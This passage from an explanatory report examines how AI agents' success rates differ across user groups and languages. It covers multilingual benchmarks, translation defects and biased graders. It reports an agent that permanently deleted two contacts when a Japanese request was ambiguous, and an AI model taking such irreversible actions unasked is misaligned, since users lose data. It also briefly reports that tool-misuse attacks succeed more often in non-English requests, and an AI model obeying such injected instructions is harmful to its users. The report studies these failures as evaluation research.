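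Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of every 100 requests from each group, but half of group B's failures go unrecorded because those users give up and phone the company instead. Group B's records then contain 60 successes in 80 attempts, a 75% success rate, so the agent appears to do 15 points better for group B than for group A. Reweighting by task does not help if the missing attempts were at the same tasks as the recorded ones.

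People who expect an agent to fail may never make the request, as with blind users who have stopped delegating some tasks. Others are missing from the data because of which platforms researchers study. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that most usage studies cover platforms based in the United States, with little evidence from Chinese ones.

A comparison of assigned and chosen tasks suggests that selection could have a large effect on success rates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assigns models a fixed set of software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on those that take a person about two hours. In ordinary conversations, Anthropic's trend line reached 50% success at about 19 hours, though this estimate required extending the line beyond the data. Part of the reason for the difference is that users could split up a long task and correct mistakes along the way.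 Anthropic also cites selection, because users bring tasks they are more confident will work. The two studies measured success differently as well, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference is due to selection.

### How testers know who belongs to a group

Testers can ask people which group they belong to, look at their settings, or infer the group from what they write.

Asking people is usually the best way to learn about their dialect, race or disability, and Seshadri and colleagues relied on it. But asking creates a record of sensitive facts, and people who fear misuse may refuse to answer. Those who do answer may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions, using methods designed to protect their privacy. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American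 workers, and the analysis excluded people with fewer than five sessions.

Using settings to identify a user's group requires no extra questions, but settings often measure something other than group membership. A Hindi speaker may keep the interface in English, and an internet address shows which country someone is in, not which language they grew up with. This method also reuses information that people gave for a different purpose. Someone who turns on screen-reader support to use the product may not want to appear in a dataset of blind people.

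Inference from text can cover far more people, but it assigns them traits they never chose to disclose. It also finds only members who write in a recognisable way. If a dialect speaker writes to an agent in standard English, a program will probably put that person in the wrong group.

Mislabelling usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have success rates of 80% and 60%, and the tester puts 20% of each group in the other. The group labelled A has a success rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, and the group labelled B has 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. The measured gap is 12 points, which is 60% of the true 20-point gap. When the groups are the same size and the same share e of each is mislabelled, the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true gap.

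The loss is greater when one group is small. If group B makes up only 10% of users and the tester still mislabels 20% of each group, most people labelled B belong to A. Only about 28% of the gap remains, so a 20-point gap is measured as less than 6 points. If testers know the error rates, for example because some users have also stated their group, they can correct for this. But the calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to success. If the tester is more likely to mislabel people whose attempts fail, the measured gap can be too large or reversed.

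Protecting privacy can remove small groups from the results. In its January report, Anthropic filtered out countries, and combinations of country and task, with fewer than 15 conversations and 5 accounts. Its country charts included only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. The intersectional groups that model cards were meant to cover are the most likely to fall below such limits.

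### What developers' usage data can support

Developers have field data on a scale that no assigned-task study can match. Anthropic has published several analyses of success by type of user, which show what adjustment can and cannot do.

In its March report, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, the difference was about 3 points, and it was about 4 points after further adjustment for the model, country and type of use. Differences in tasks probably explain some of the gap, but not all of it. People may improve with practice, but those who got poor results may also have left before six months, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data do not include them.

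Comparisons of countries are harder to interpret. Anthropic's January report estimated "education" as the years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's messages. Success was lower in countries where this figure was higher. Among American states, success was higher where the figure was higher, but this relationship was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks. Neither pattern shows whether a more educated person gets better results from Claude than a less educated person in the same place.

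Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the analysis most relevant to agents, covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user was judged to have succeeded and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The sessions being compared had the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and their users had the same broad type of occupation.

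That is careful matching, but the expertise rating and the success rating come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. If Claude misunderstood a user's dialect and the conversation went badly, it might rate that user as a novice, and the failure would then have contributed to the rating that seems to explain it. The result is good evidence that sessions that look expert tend to succeed, but weaker evidence that expertise causes the success.

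The measure of success also has to work the same way for every group, as the occupational results show. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. On the looser measure of at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, and Anthropic suggests this may be because they are more likely to say when they got what they asked for. A group whose members rarely confirm a good result would score lower on verified success even if the agent served them just as well.

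Groups can also differ in the kinds of problems they run into, so comparing only the sessions that ran into trouble may not compare recovery from the same difficulties. Verified success in those sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts, but experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, the estimated value of the task was about twice as high. The novices were probably stuck on more routine problems, so the 11-point difference does not measure only how much better experts are at rescuing a failing agent.

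In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations through a tool that returns only totals. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's own data, which contain less casual and creative use.

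Reading a sample of conversations, with users' permission, would help check the ratings. For its January report, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. It concluded that Claude's ratings were "directionally accurate" but not exact, and that the sample did not fully represent ordinary use. To compare groups, a developer would need to repeat this check within each one, because a rater that is right equally often for each group may still rate one too high and another too low.

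## How much less do agents accomplish in languages other than English?

Agents fail more often in languages with less text available for training AI models. In *BABELARENA*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 tasks from four existing benchmarks into up to 22 languages besides English. They translated the tool descriptions and data as well as the requests. The tasks include ordering food, planning trips, shopping and customer service. Five models attempted every task three times in each language.

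The seven high-resource languages are English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The eight medium-resource languages include Hindi, Korean and Thai. The eight low-resource languages, which have little training text, are Belarusian, Burmese, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Telugu.

| Model | Success rate: high | medium | low | All-of-3 success: high | medium | low |
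|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 34.3% | 33.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 34.3% | 33.6% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 27.4% | 25.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 32.4% | 29.5% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 26.3% | 25.1% | 21.9% |

The gap in success rate between high- and low-resource languages ranges from 5.7 points for Qwen 3.7 Max to 9.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 completes about seven tasks in a low-resource language for every eight in a high-resource one. The gaps in all-of-3 success are smaller, at 4.4 to 6.4 points, but the proportional losses are about the same because those rates are lower to begin with.

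These figures probably understate the gap with English, because the high-resource average includes six languages besides English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* directly compares English with ten other widely spoken languages: French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Its agents work on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and both the request and the contents of the apps are in the user's language. The table gives any-of-3 success.

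| Agent's model | English | Average of ten languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 points |

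Claude Opus 4.7's gap is smallest when measured by any-of-3 success, and it nearly doubles, to 17.5 points, when all three attempts must succeed. Opus 4.7 has the highest success rate in both columns. A Hindi or Turkish speaker who chose an agent only by the size of the gap would pick Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeds less often than Opus 4.7.

Losses varied widely across the ten languages. Across the seven agents, they were largest in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. But Opus 4.7 solved about 71% of tasks in German, Italian and Mandarin alike, compared with 79% in Spanish and just under 70% in Japanese. So neither the Latin alphabet nor plentiful training text guarantees a good result. Losses also varied by kind of task. Opus 4.7 lost 12.6 points on searching for information and 11.9 on handling ambiguous requests, but only 2.6 on adapting to changes during a task.

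### Do larger models close the gap?

*OmnilingualGAIA2* also compares four models from the Qwen 3.5 family. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Three of the four use only some of their parameters at a time. The table gives their success rates on single attempts.

| Total parameters | Parameters in use at once | English | Gap to the other ten | Other languages as a share of English |
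|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.8% | 8.1 points | 55% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7% | 7.5 points | 62% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.5% | 10.4 points | 62% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6% | 12.7 points | 60% |

The gap is largest for the largest model and tends to be wider for models that do better in English, but it doesn't rise steadily with either measure of size. Among the three stronger models, success in the other languages is a nearly constant share of the English rate. Scale helped every language, and it helped the others by about the same proportion as English. Equal proportional gains still widen the gap in failures per hundred requests between Hindi and English speakers. These models are also fairly weak even in English.

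More reasoning time didn't remove the gap either. The researchers ran Opus 4.7 at two high effort settings in Italian, Japanese and Turkish. The higher setting reduced the average any-of-3 gap from 9.2 to 7.8 points, but the gap was still 18.9 points on Japanese tasks that required a series of actions.

### When only the request is in another language

A Thai speaker might use an American airline's agent, whose tools and records are in English, or a Thai shop's agent, where everything is in Thai. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested these situations separately in *SEATauBench*. They adapted 278 shop, airline and telecom tasks from the successor to *τ-bench* into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, and changed one part of the setting at a time.

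| What is in the other language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions | 55% |
| The conversation, tool descriptions, company rules and data | 51% |

Translating only the conversation lowered the success rate by one point, while translating everything lowered it by 11. The 55% figure is less certain than the others because it comes from two agents instead of three, and leaving out a strong agent would lower the average even if language had no effect. With everything translated, success ranged from 58% in Mandarin to 45% in Thai.

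A good English result also did little to predict which jobs an agent could do in other languages. In English, Qwen3-235B did best on the shop tasks, with a 59% success rate. With everything translated, it did worst on them, at 25%. English success rates did closely track average success rates in the other languages, but they were a poorer guide to consistency over repeated runs, especially in Thai.

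Translating only the request can lower an agent's accuracy by much more than one point, even when the system behind the agent stays in English. An earlier paper, *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), tested this in 11 languages. On GAIA, a set of research questions that often require browsing the web, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 answered 47.4% correctly in English and 35.8% on average in the other languages. On mathematics and programming tasks, agents did almost equally well in every language.

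Hofman and colleagues attribute this difference to how much of each task is ordinary language. Equations and code stay the same in a Korean request, but nearly every word of a research question changes. When they gave the GAIA agent the mathematics problems, its language gap disappeared, so the agent's design was not the main cause. Translating the GAIA questions back into English before the agent attempted them raised success from 35.8% to 42%, recovering about half of the loss. Some of the rest may come from errors in translating twice.

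Hofman and colleagues found a larger loss than Nguyen and colleagues, and the difference in tasks is a likelier reason than the difference in languages. A research question arrives in one message, and misreading a single condition can make the answer wrong. A customer service agent can ask again, and it often works with order numbers and names that are the same in any language. The age of the models does not explain the gap, since both groups tested GPT-5 mini and it still lost about 10 points on GAIA.

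Hofman and colleagues also tested whether malicious instructions could make an agent misuse its tools. These attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time when requests were in English and 47.3% on average when they were in the other languages. A developer who tested an agent's defences only in English would therefore overestimate how well they protect people who use other languages.

### Wrong-language arguments and failed searches

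An agent can interpret a request correctly, choose the right function and still fail because it supplies an argument in the wrong language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Spanish speaker ordering food. The model calls the food-ordering function but fills in the arguments in English, and the software can't process the order.

An ordinary test records this only as a failed call. To find the cause, Chauhan and colleagues check five things in order: whether the model called a function when it should have, whether it chose the right one, whether it supplied every required argument, whether the text was in the right language, and whether the whole call was correct. They found that training a model on correct examples removed a large share of the language errors, so developers have a fairly simple way to reduce them.

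When a user writes in a language other than English, the agent has to work out which language each function argument needs. Some functions need a fixed English code, such as an order status, and the call fails if the agent translates it.

Working in another language is harder when the agent has to search a product catalogue, because it must guess the words that the shop uses. In the shopping tasks that Kuang and colleagues studied, the search function ranks products by how many words they share with the query. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 6 searches per task in English and 30 in low-resource languages. Across the five models, 54% to 69% of searches in low-resource languages returned nothing, compared with 6% to 17% in English.

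One task required Qwen 3.8 Max to put four products in a cart. In English, it needed 25 tool calls, five of them searches. In Telugu, it started by searching for English phrases, which matched nothing in the Telugu catalogue. It kept rephrasing, but Telugu queries didn't bring up the products it needed until around its 160th call. It made 201 tool calls in total, including 158 searches, 126 of which returned nothing.

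Switching to the right language isn't always enough. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 found the right parka at once in English by searching for "Himalayan". In Belarusian it tried one wording after another until its 102nd call, making 90 searches compared with four in English.

Both attempts ended with the right products in the cart, so the difference from English shows up only in the number of tool calls. A real customer might have given up long before the agent succeeded.

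The English queries may occur because models tend to work through English whatever the user's language. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) asked models to plan the same tasks in up to 41 languages, using a small set of tools that included a translator. On the five public benchmarks the researchers adapted, the models used the translator more than any other tool. They also wrote their reasoning almost entirely in English, even for requests in Hindi script, and when told to stop going through English, they complied less than 1% of the time.

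Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much a model's choice of steps changes with the language. A model doesn't always repeat its own steps even in one language, so they used the similarity between runs in the same language as the baseline. On their scale, two runs of Llama 4 Maverick in the same language scored about 0.90. Runs in two different languages scored 0.64, or 71% as much. For three other large models, the score across languages was between 71% and 73% of the score within one language.

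That figure overstates the agreement, because two unrelated sets of steps also look similar by this measure more than half the time. Correcting for chance lowers it to about a fifth. The study compared planned tool calls without executing them, so it shows that agents plan different steps in different languages but not how often those different steps fail. The difference matters to developers even when the agent succeeds, because a safeguard tested on the English steps may not cover the Hindi ones.

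Agents can also miss a person whose name appears in Latin letters in one app and in Japanese characters in another. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Opus 4.7 often searched for only one form of a name, sometimes after mentioning both in its reasoning. Problems with scripts affected 88 of 939 Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi tasks. The researchers estimate that these mistakes lowered any-of-3 success by about two points.

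### One contact or two?

Another task in *OmnilingualGAIA2* shows how a small grammatical difference can cause data loss. The user asks the agent to "delete my contact from the US", but the phone has two contacts from the US, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

| Step | In English | In Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "My contact" means one person | The wording could mean one person or several |
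| Search | The agent finds two US contacts | The agent finds two US contacts |
| Comparison | Two matches conflict with a request about one | Two matches fit the request |
| Action | The agent asks which contact to delete | The agent deletes both |
| End state | Both contacts are still there | Both contacts are gone for good |

Opus 4.7 handled the English request correctly in all three attempts. It failed all three attempts in each of Japanese, Mandarin and Indonesian, which have no articles and don't require a plural form. It succeeded in two of three attempts in Spanish, which marks the singular as English does. In the one Spanish failure, it found only one of the two contacts, so nothing indicated a problem.

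The researchers count the Japanese failure as a translation defect because the translated request leaves out information that was in the English one. But a Japanese speaker who meant one contact could easily phrase the request the same way, since Japanese grammar doesn't require a number. The agent could have avoided the mistake in any language by asking for confirmation before it permanently deleted two contacts.

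### Fewer changes, missing steps and loops

Agents working in languages other than English use a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to change anything. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the share of Opus 4.7's tool calls that changed something was 32.1% in English and 29.9% in the other languages. It was 30.5% and 28.1% for GPT-5.4, and 29.3% and 28.0% for Kimi 2.6.

Those shifts are small, but the failures point the same way. The failure rate of Opus 4.7 was 17.0 points higher outside English. Attempts with the wrong number of changes accounted for 10.6 of those points, and poorly worded messages or answers accounted for 6.2. Errors in quantities and categories hardly increased. The agent could still do the sums in another language, but it was worse at carrying out the right set of actions. (The check on the number of changes is strict and also fails some attempts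 that end correctly.)

Sometimes the agent appears to stop too soon. Opus 4.7 made an average of 11 fewer tool calls than in English on tasks where it did worse, and about four more on tasks where it did as well. In one Spanish attempt, it had to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. It mentioned saving the apartments in its reasoning but never saved them.

Some agents don't give up early in other languages. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls outside English, and the increase was just as large on tasks it still solved as on tasks it no longer solved. Kuang and colleagues had an AI model label the main error in 1,600 failed attempts in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Tool errors and repeating steps without progress made up larger shares of the failures in Thai and Tamil. A limit on the number of steps would therefore cut off some agents and would not help those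 that stop on their own.

Few failures look like language problems. Labels that explicitly concerned language, such as replying in the wrong one, covered only 3% to 5% of each model's failures. Nguyen and colleagues also found mostly ordinary mistakes: leaving out a required action, breaking a company rule or misreading the task. A tester who looked only for mistranslated words would therefore miss most of the harm. With everything translated, the two most common types of mistake each occurred about six times per 100 agent messages, roughly 1.3 times the English rate. Errors in arguments increased much more, to 2.8 times the English rate, but still occurred less than once per 100 messages.

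### Higher costs and replies in English

An agent uses more tokens in a low-resource language even when it takes the same number of steps, because the same text breaks into more pieces. On the food, shopping and travel services that Kuang and colleagues tested, agents read 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens in low-resource languages as in English and wrote 1.2 to 1.7 times as many, while the number of messages stayed about the same. The opening instructions, tool descriptions and request alone took 1.9 to 2.5 times as many tokens, and an agent reads them again at every step.

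Kuang and colleagues also compared customer service attempts that succeeded in both English and another language with the same number of messages and tool calls. The agents still read 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tokens in low-resource languages, so failed attempts do not explain the difference. Lower success rates further increase the number of tokens used per completed task.

Long text can also cause failures directly, because a model can only take in a limited amount at once. With the default limit, the agents in *OmnilingualGAIA2* that used open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran out of room in up to 20% of attempts in Mandarin, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. The researchers rescored these failed attempts with a higher limit, so the published gaps leave out failures that users on the default setting would have.

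Agents also switch to English while talking to users. Kuang and colleagues used an AI model to check everything the user could read, and counted an attempt as consistent only if all of that text was in the right language. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98.6% of attempts were consistent in high-resource languages and 83.8% in low-resource ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 90.4% and 86.7%. In a sample of 2,000 inconsistent attempts, 91% of the switches were to English.

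Many of these lapses are short announcements before a tool call, such as "Let me check the weather now", and they do not affect the success score. That example is harmless, but a user who can't read English would have a serious problem if the agent asked in English for permission to make a payment. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often an agent replied in the right language and how consistently it completed its tasks, so testers have to measure the two separately.

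## How much of a measured language gap comes from the test itself?

An agent can do a task correctly in another language and still be marked wrong because of an error in the translation or the grader. For one GAIA question, the correct answer is CUB, the three-letter sports code for Cuba. The Arabic answer key had the word for "lion cub" instead, so an agent that answered "CUB" would fail. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, found this mistake in the machine translation that Hofman and colleagues had used to measure the language gap.

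An answer key can also be wrong because the translator changed too little. In German, a rook is a "Turm", so a player writes the move Rd5 as Td5. If the German key still lists Rd5, an agent that gives the correct German notation fails.

### Why an agent test is harder to translate than a quiz

In an agent test, the request, the database, the tools, the simulated user and the grader all refer to the same things, so their translations have to agree. If the request and the product catalogue translate "parka" differently, the agent may not find the coat, even if both translations are good. As Kuang and colleagues point out, translating the simulated user's instructions can also change how that user behaves, and software written to extract answers from English text may fail on another language's word order.

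Names cause similar problems. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested a Japanese machine translation of the tasks from *τ-bench* and its successor. The customers' names stayed in English in the database, but the simulated user wrote them in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words. The agent then searched for the katakana name and found no match.

Other mistakes are hard to spot because the translation reads well. One *OmnilingualGAIA2* task concerns events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions translated "titles" with a word for job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the English task in all three attempts, but in each of those languages it filtered by people's jobs and failed all three. The Indonesian version contained the same mistake, but the agent interpreted the request correctly and succeeded every time.

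The English original can be faulty too. Yano and colleagues repaired 18 of the 164 airline and shop tasks because the tasks were impossible or had several reasonable outcomes and the grader accepted only one. Impossible tasks make a language gap look smaller. If 10% of the tasks are impossible and the gap on the rest is 20 points, the measured gap is 18 points.

### What happens when people correct the translations?

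Kim and colleagues corrected translations of 165 GAIA questions into Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Simple programs checked that each translation was in the right language, kept its numbers and web addresses, and did not give away the answer. AI models then made separate yes-or-no judgments on fluency, accuracy, cultural fit and whether the answer matched the question. A bilingual linguist revised each task with these results on screen, and a second linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed the revision. The share of tasks edited ranged from 81% in German to 100% in Hindi.

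The table compares the English success rate with the average for the five other languages.

| Model | English | Other languages, before correction | Other languages, after correction | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% | 27.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% | 32.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 40.6 points | 19.4 points |

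The gap shrank by between about 50% and 70%, depending on the model. Individual gains ranged from 10.9 points for GPT-5.4 in Portuguese to 32.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Hindi. The remaining gaps ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic. The smallest gap amounts to five questions out of 165, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the original gap was measurement error. They are probably right, but the reviewers also changed some of the tasks. One question was about returning bottles for a refund on an American road trip. The Korean version now has Korean roads, metric units, a Korean recycling scheme and a different date. The English score still comes from the American question, so the two scores are no longer for the same task. The Korean question could be easier, for instance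 if information about the Korean scheme is easier to find online.

The reviewers also adjusted difficulty, sometimes making questions harder. One English question is a riddle written backwards. The machine translation had put most of it into ordinary Korean, which made it easier to read, so the reviewers reversed the whole sentence. A change like that should lower the score, so the gains don't simply reflect easier questions.

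After the tasks were corrected, Gemini 3.1 Pro's outcome changed on 67.9% of those where reviewers had found a mismatch between question and answer, about half of those with cultural or difficulty problems, and 40.6% of those with awkward wording. This fits the view that wrong answer keys distorted the results most.

However, many tasks had several problems, and the figures count changes in both directions. Agents also vary from run to run, so some outcomes would have changed without any edits. Running the uncorrected questions twice would have shown how many. Reporting repaired tasks separately from relocated ones would have shown how much of the gain came from fixing errors.

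### Which failures are the agent's fault?

*OmnilingualGAIA2* looked for the cause of individual failures instead of correcting the test. It studied Claude Opus 4.7 in ten languages. An AI model compared each failed attempt with a successful English attempt at the same task and attributed the failure to the agent, the translation or the grader. If a bad translation led the agent into a mistake, the failure counted as a translation error. The analysis excluded attempts that had crashed.

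They attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the grader. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's share runs from 50% to 61%.

These figures depend on which failures the researchers sampled. A serious translation defect usually breaks every attempt, while an agent's slip may spoil only one of three. The researchers therefore sampled two kinds of task separately:

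| Result in the other language | Translation | Grader | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never succeeded | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| The agent succeeded in some attempts | 12% | 13% | 75% |

The researchers weighted each row by its number of failed attempts, because examining only the total failures would attribute most of the gap to translation. The published shares imply that total failures accounted for a little under half of the failed attempts. With a weight of 48%, translation's share is 0.48 × 59% + 0.52 × 12%, or about 35%.

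Part of the agent's share of the gap may be ordinary unreliability. The comparison starts with tasks the agent had solved in English, and it would also have failed some of these if it had tried them again in English. The researchers sorted 6,056 combinations of task and language by whether the agent succeeded always, sometimes or never. It did worse than in English in 1,798 and better in 720, so much of the variation has some cause other than English being easier.

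Five linguists checked a sample of the AI model's decisions. They confirmed 128 of the 140 they could judge, or 91%. They could see the model's decision before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. In Japanese, they confirmed only 15 of 22 and attributed several failures to the translation that the model had attributed to the agent. The check didn't cover Turkish, where the agent's estimated share was highest, at 77%.

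The 35% figure describes failed attempts, and translation defects probably explain a larger share of the gap in any-of-3 success. The researchers estimate that these defects made 6.4% of all combinations impossible. Their figures imply that in about 5% of combinations, a defect blocked a task that the agent had solved at least once in English. The any-of-3 gap in the same data is about 8 points, so about 3 points would remain if the agent had solved all of those tasks with correct translations.

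### How much does careful translation help?

Kuang and colleagues compared three ways of translating 40 tasks into Chinese. Translating each piece of text independently left broken references, such as a product with two different names, in 20% of tasks. Using one agreed translation for each shared name reduced this to 7.5%.

The full method reduced the share of faulty tasks to 2.5%. An AI agent first traces how text moves through the test and marks items that must stay unchanged, such as order codes. After translation, three AI models run the original and translated versions with the same actions and compare the results. People then review every problem the models report. The method used 3.35 times as many tokens as independent translation. The test had only 40 tasks, so the improvement is from eight faulty tasks to one. The result is also for Chinese, a high-resource language, and the method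 may work less well in Khmer or Lao.

Kuang and colleagues also rated 200 translated texts in each language from 1 to 5. The average was 4.28 for high-resource languages, 4.02 for medium-resource ones and 3.91 for low-resource ones. Human experts rated the high-resource texts, but GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models that had checked the translations, rated the rest. If it is more lenient than the human experts, the true difference in quality is larger. A few texts can also have serious errors even when the average is near 4, and one wrong product name is enough to break a task. Some of the gap between high- and low-resource languages in their results may therefore come from worse translations.

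Yano and colleagues did a similar comparison in Japanese. They made one version of the tasks using Nguyen and colleagues' machine-translation method. For the other, they replaced American names, airports and prices with Japanese ones, had people review the translation, and repaired faulty tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol classified each failure as caused by the agent, the simulated user or the test.

The difference was largest for the shop tasks. In 342 attempts by GLM-5.2, the test caused 54 failures in the machine-translated version and 4 in the careful one. GLM-5.2's success rate rose from 75% to 82%, and a large Qwen 3.5 model's from 69% to 85%. The main problem was that the tool descriptions were in Japanese but the tools accepted only English arguments. The same problem might explain part of the large drop that Nguyen and colleagues found on shop tasks. The two versions gave similar results on the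 airline and telecom tasks.

A gap remained even on tasks that had needed no repairs. Yano and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of these tasks, and the Japanese score was lower than the English one in 28 of the 33 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.8 points lower in Japanese than in English on airline tasks, but 5.8 points higher on telecom tasks.

Even the careful version had faults that affected Japanese more than English. The simulated user followed its instructions less closely in Japanese. An instruction about output format also led Kimi K3 to send customers computer-readable text instead of ordinary sentences, which contributed to its 36.7-point loss on shop tasks.

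### Are AI graders equally strict in every language?

Testers usually check an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of verdicts on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a grader and a person each pass 80% of attempts and agree on 90% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of attempts. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

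Kappa can also be misleading. On one type of task in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the grader and the human raters marked almost every attempt as a failure. They agreed more than 87% of the time, but kappa was 0 because chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement.

The same researchers tested their grader on 153 attempts whose results depended on its judgement rather than a fixed rule. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.97 in English and Mandarin and 0.89 in Turkish, the lowest of the 11 languages. That corresponds to about two disagreements in English and eight in Turkish. This is a good result, but the researchers had translated English attempts and kept the original human verdicts. The test therefore shows that translation rarely changed the grader's verdicts, but not that Turkish speakers would agree with the grader about messages an agent wrote in Turkish.

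The grader also made some clear mistakes. It failed a Spanish attempt for misspelling a guest's name as "Dupon", although the agent had correctly written "Dupont". It rejected two Japanese emails for leaving out the currency but accepted a third that also left it out.

Other studies have found much larger differences between languages. Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as graders in 25 languages and measured how consistent each model's verdicts were across languages. The average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, was about 0.3. *BabelJudge* (2026) had a small Qwen model choose between good answers and deliberately damaged ones. The model's reliability score, which includes a penalty for bias, differed by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili. These figures give testers good reason to check their graders, but they are weaker evidence of how well a current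 grader would do, because the models tested are older or smaller than the best current ones.

The language of the grader's instructions also matters. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), AI models judged whether agents had met the requirements of software tasks. They judged 42.75% of requirements as met when their instructions were entirely in Hindi, but only 23.19% when the instructions were partly in Hindi. A tester could mistake such a difference for a language gap in the agent. GPT-4o gave the highest ratings in English and Gemini in Arabic and Hindi, so the choice of grader could also affect which language appeared better served.

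Many researchers don't check for these problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI graders for several languages or for low-resource ones. Most relied on a single grader, and human checks in those languages were often inadequate.

Fixed rules can be unfair too. *OmnilingualGAIA2* fails any attempt in which the agent makes a different number of changes from the reference solution. In one task, the agent forgot a guest, deleted the calendar event and created it again with the full guest list. The attempt failed because of the extra changes, even though the end state was correct. An Indonesian attempt failed because the agent saved one apartment twice, making 14 saves instead of 13.

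This rule also applies in English, but it lowers scores more in other languages if agents make and correct more mistakes in them. The researchers classed these cases as agent errors, so the agent's 55% share includes some attempts that ended correctly. Such corrections can still cause harm, since deleting a real event might send every guest a cancellation.

Scoring rules can hide failures as well. The original *τ-bench* software left out attempts in which the agent kept sending empty or malformed replies. Under that rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks, but it scored 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures. Leaving out such attempts can hide a gap between languages, as can leaving out requests that a safety filter blocks.

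### Why do the estimates differ?

Corrections removed between 50% and 70% of the gap in Kim and colleagues' study, while *OmnilingualGAIA2* attributes 45% of its gap to the test (35% to translation and 10% to grading). Translation quality is one likely reason for the difference. Kim and colleagues started with an older translation that had errors even in the answer key. *OmnilingualGAIA2* used a newer translation model and a shared list of terms, so its translations probably had fewer errors.

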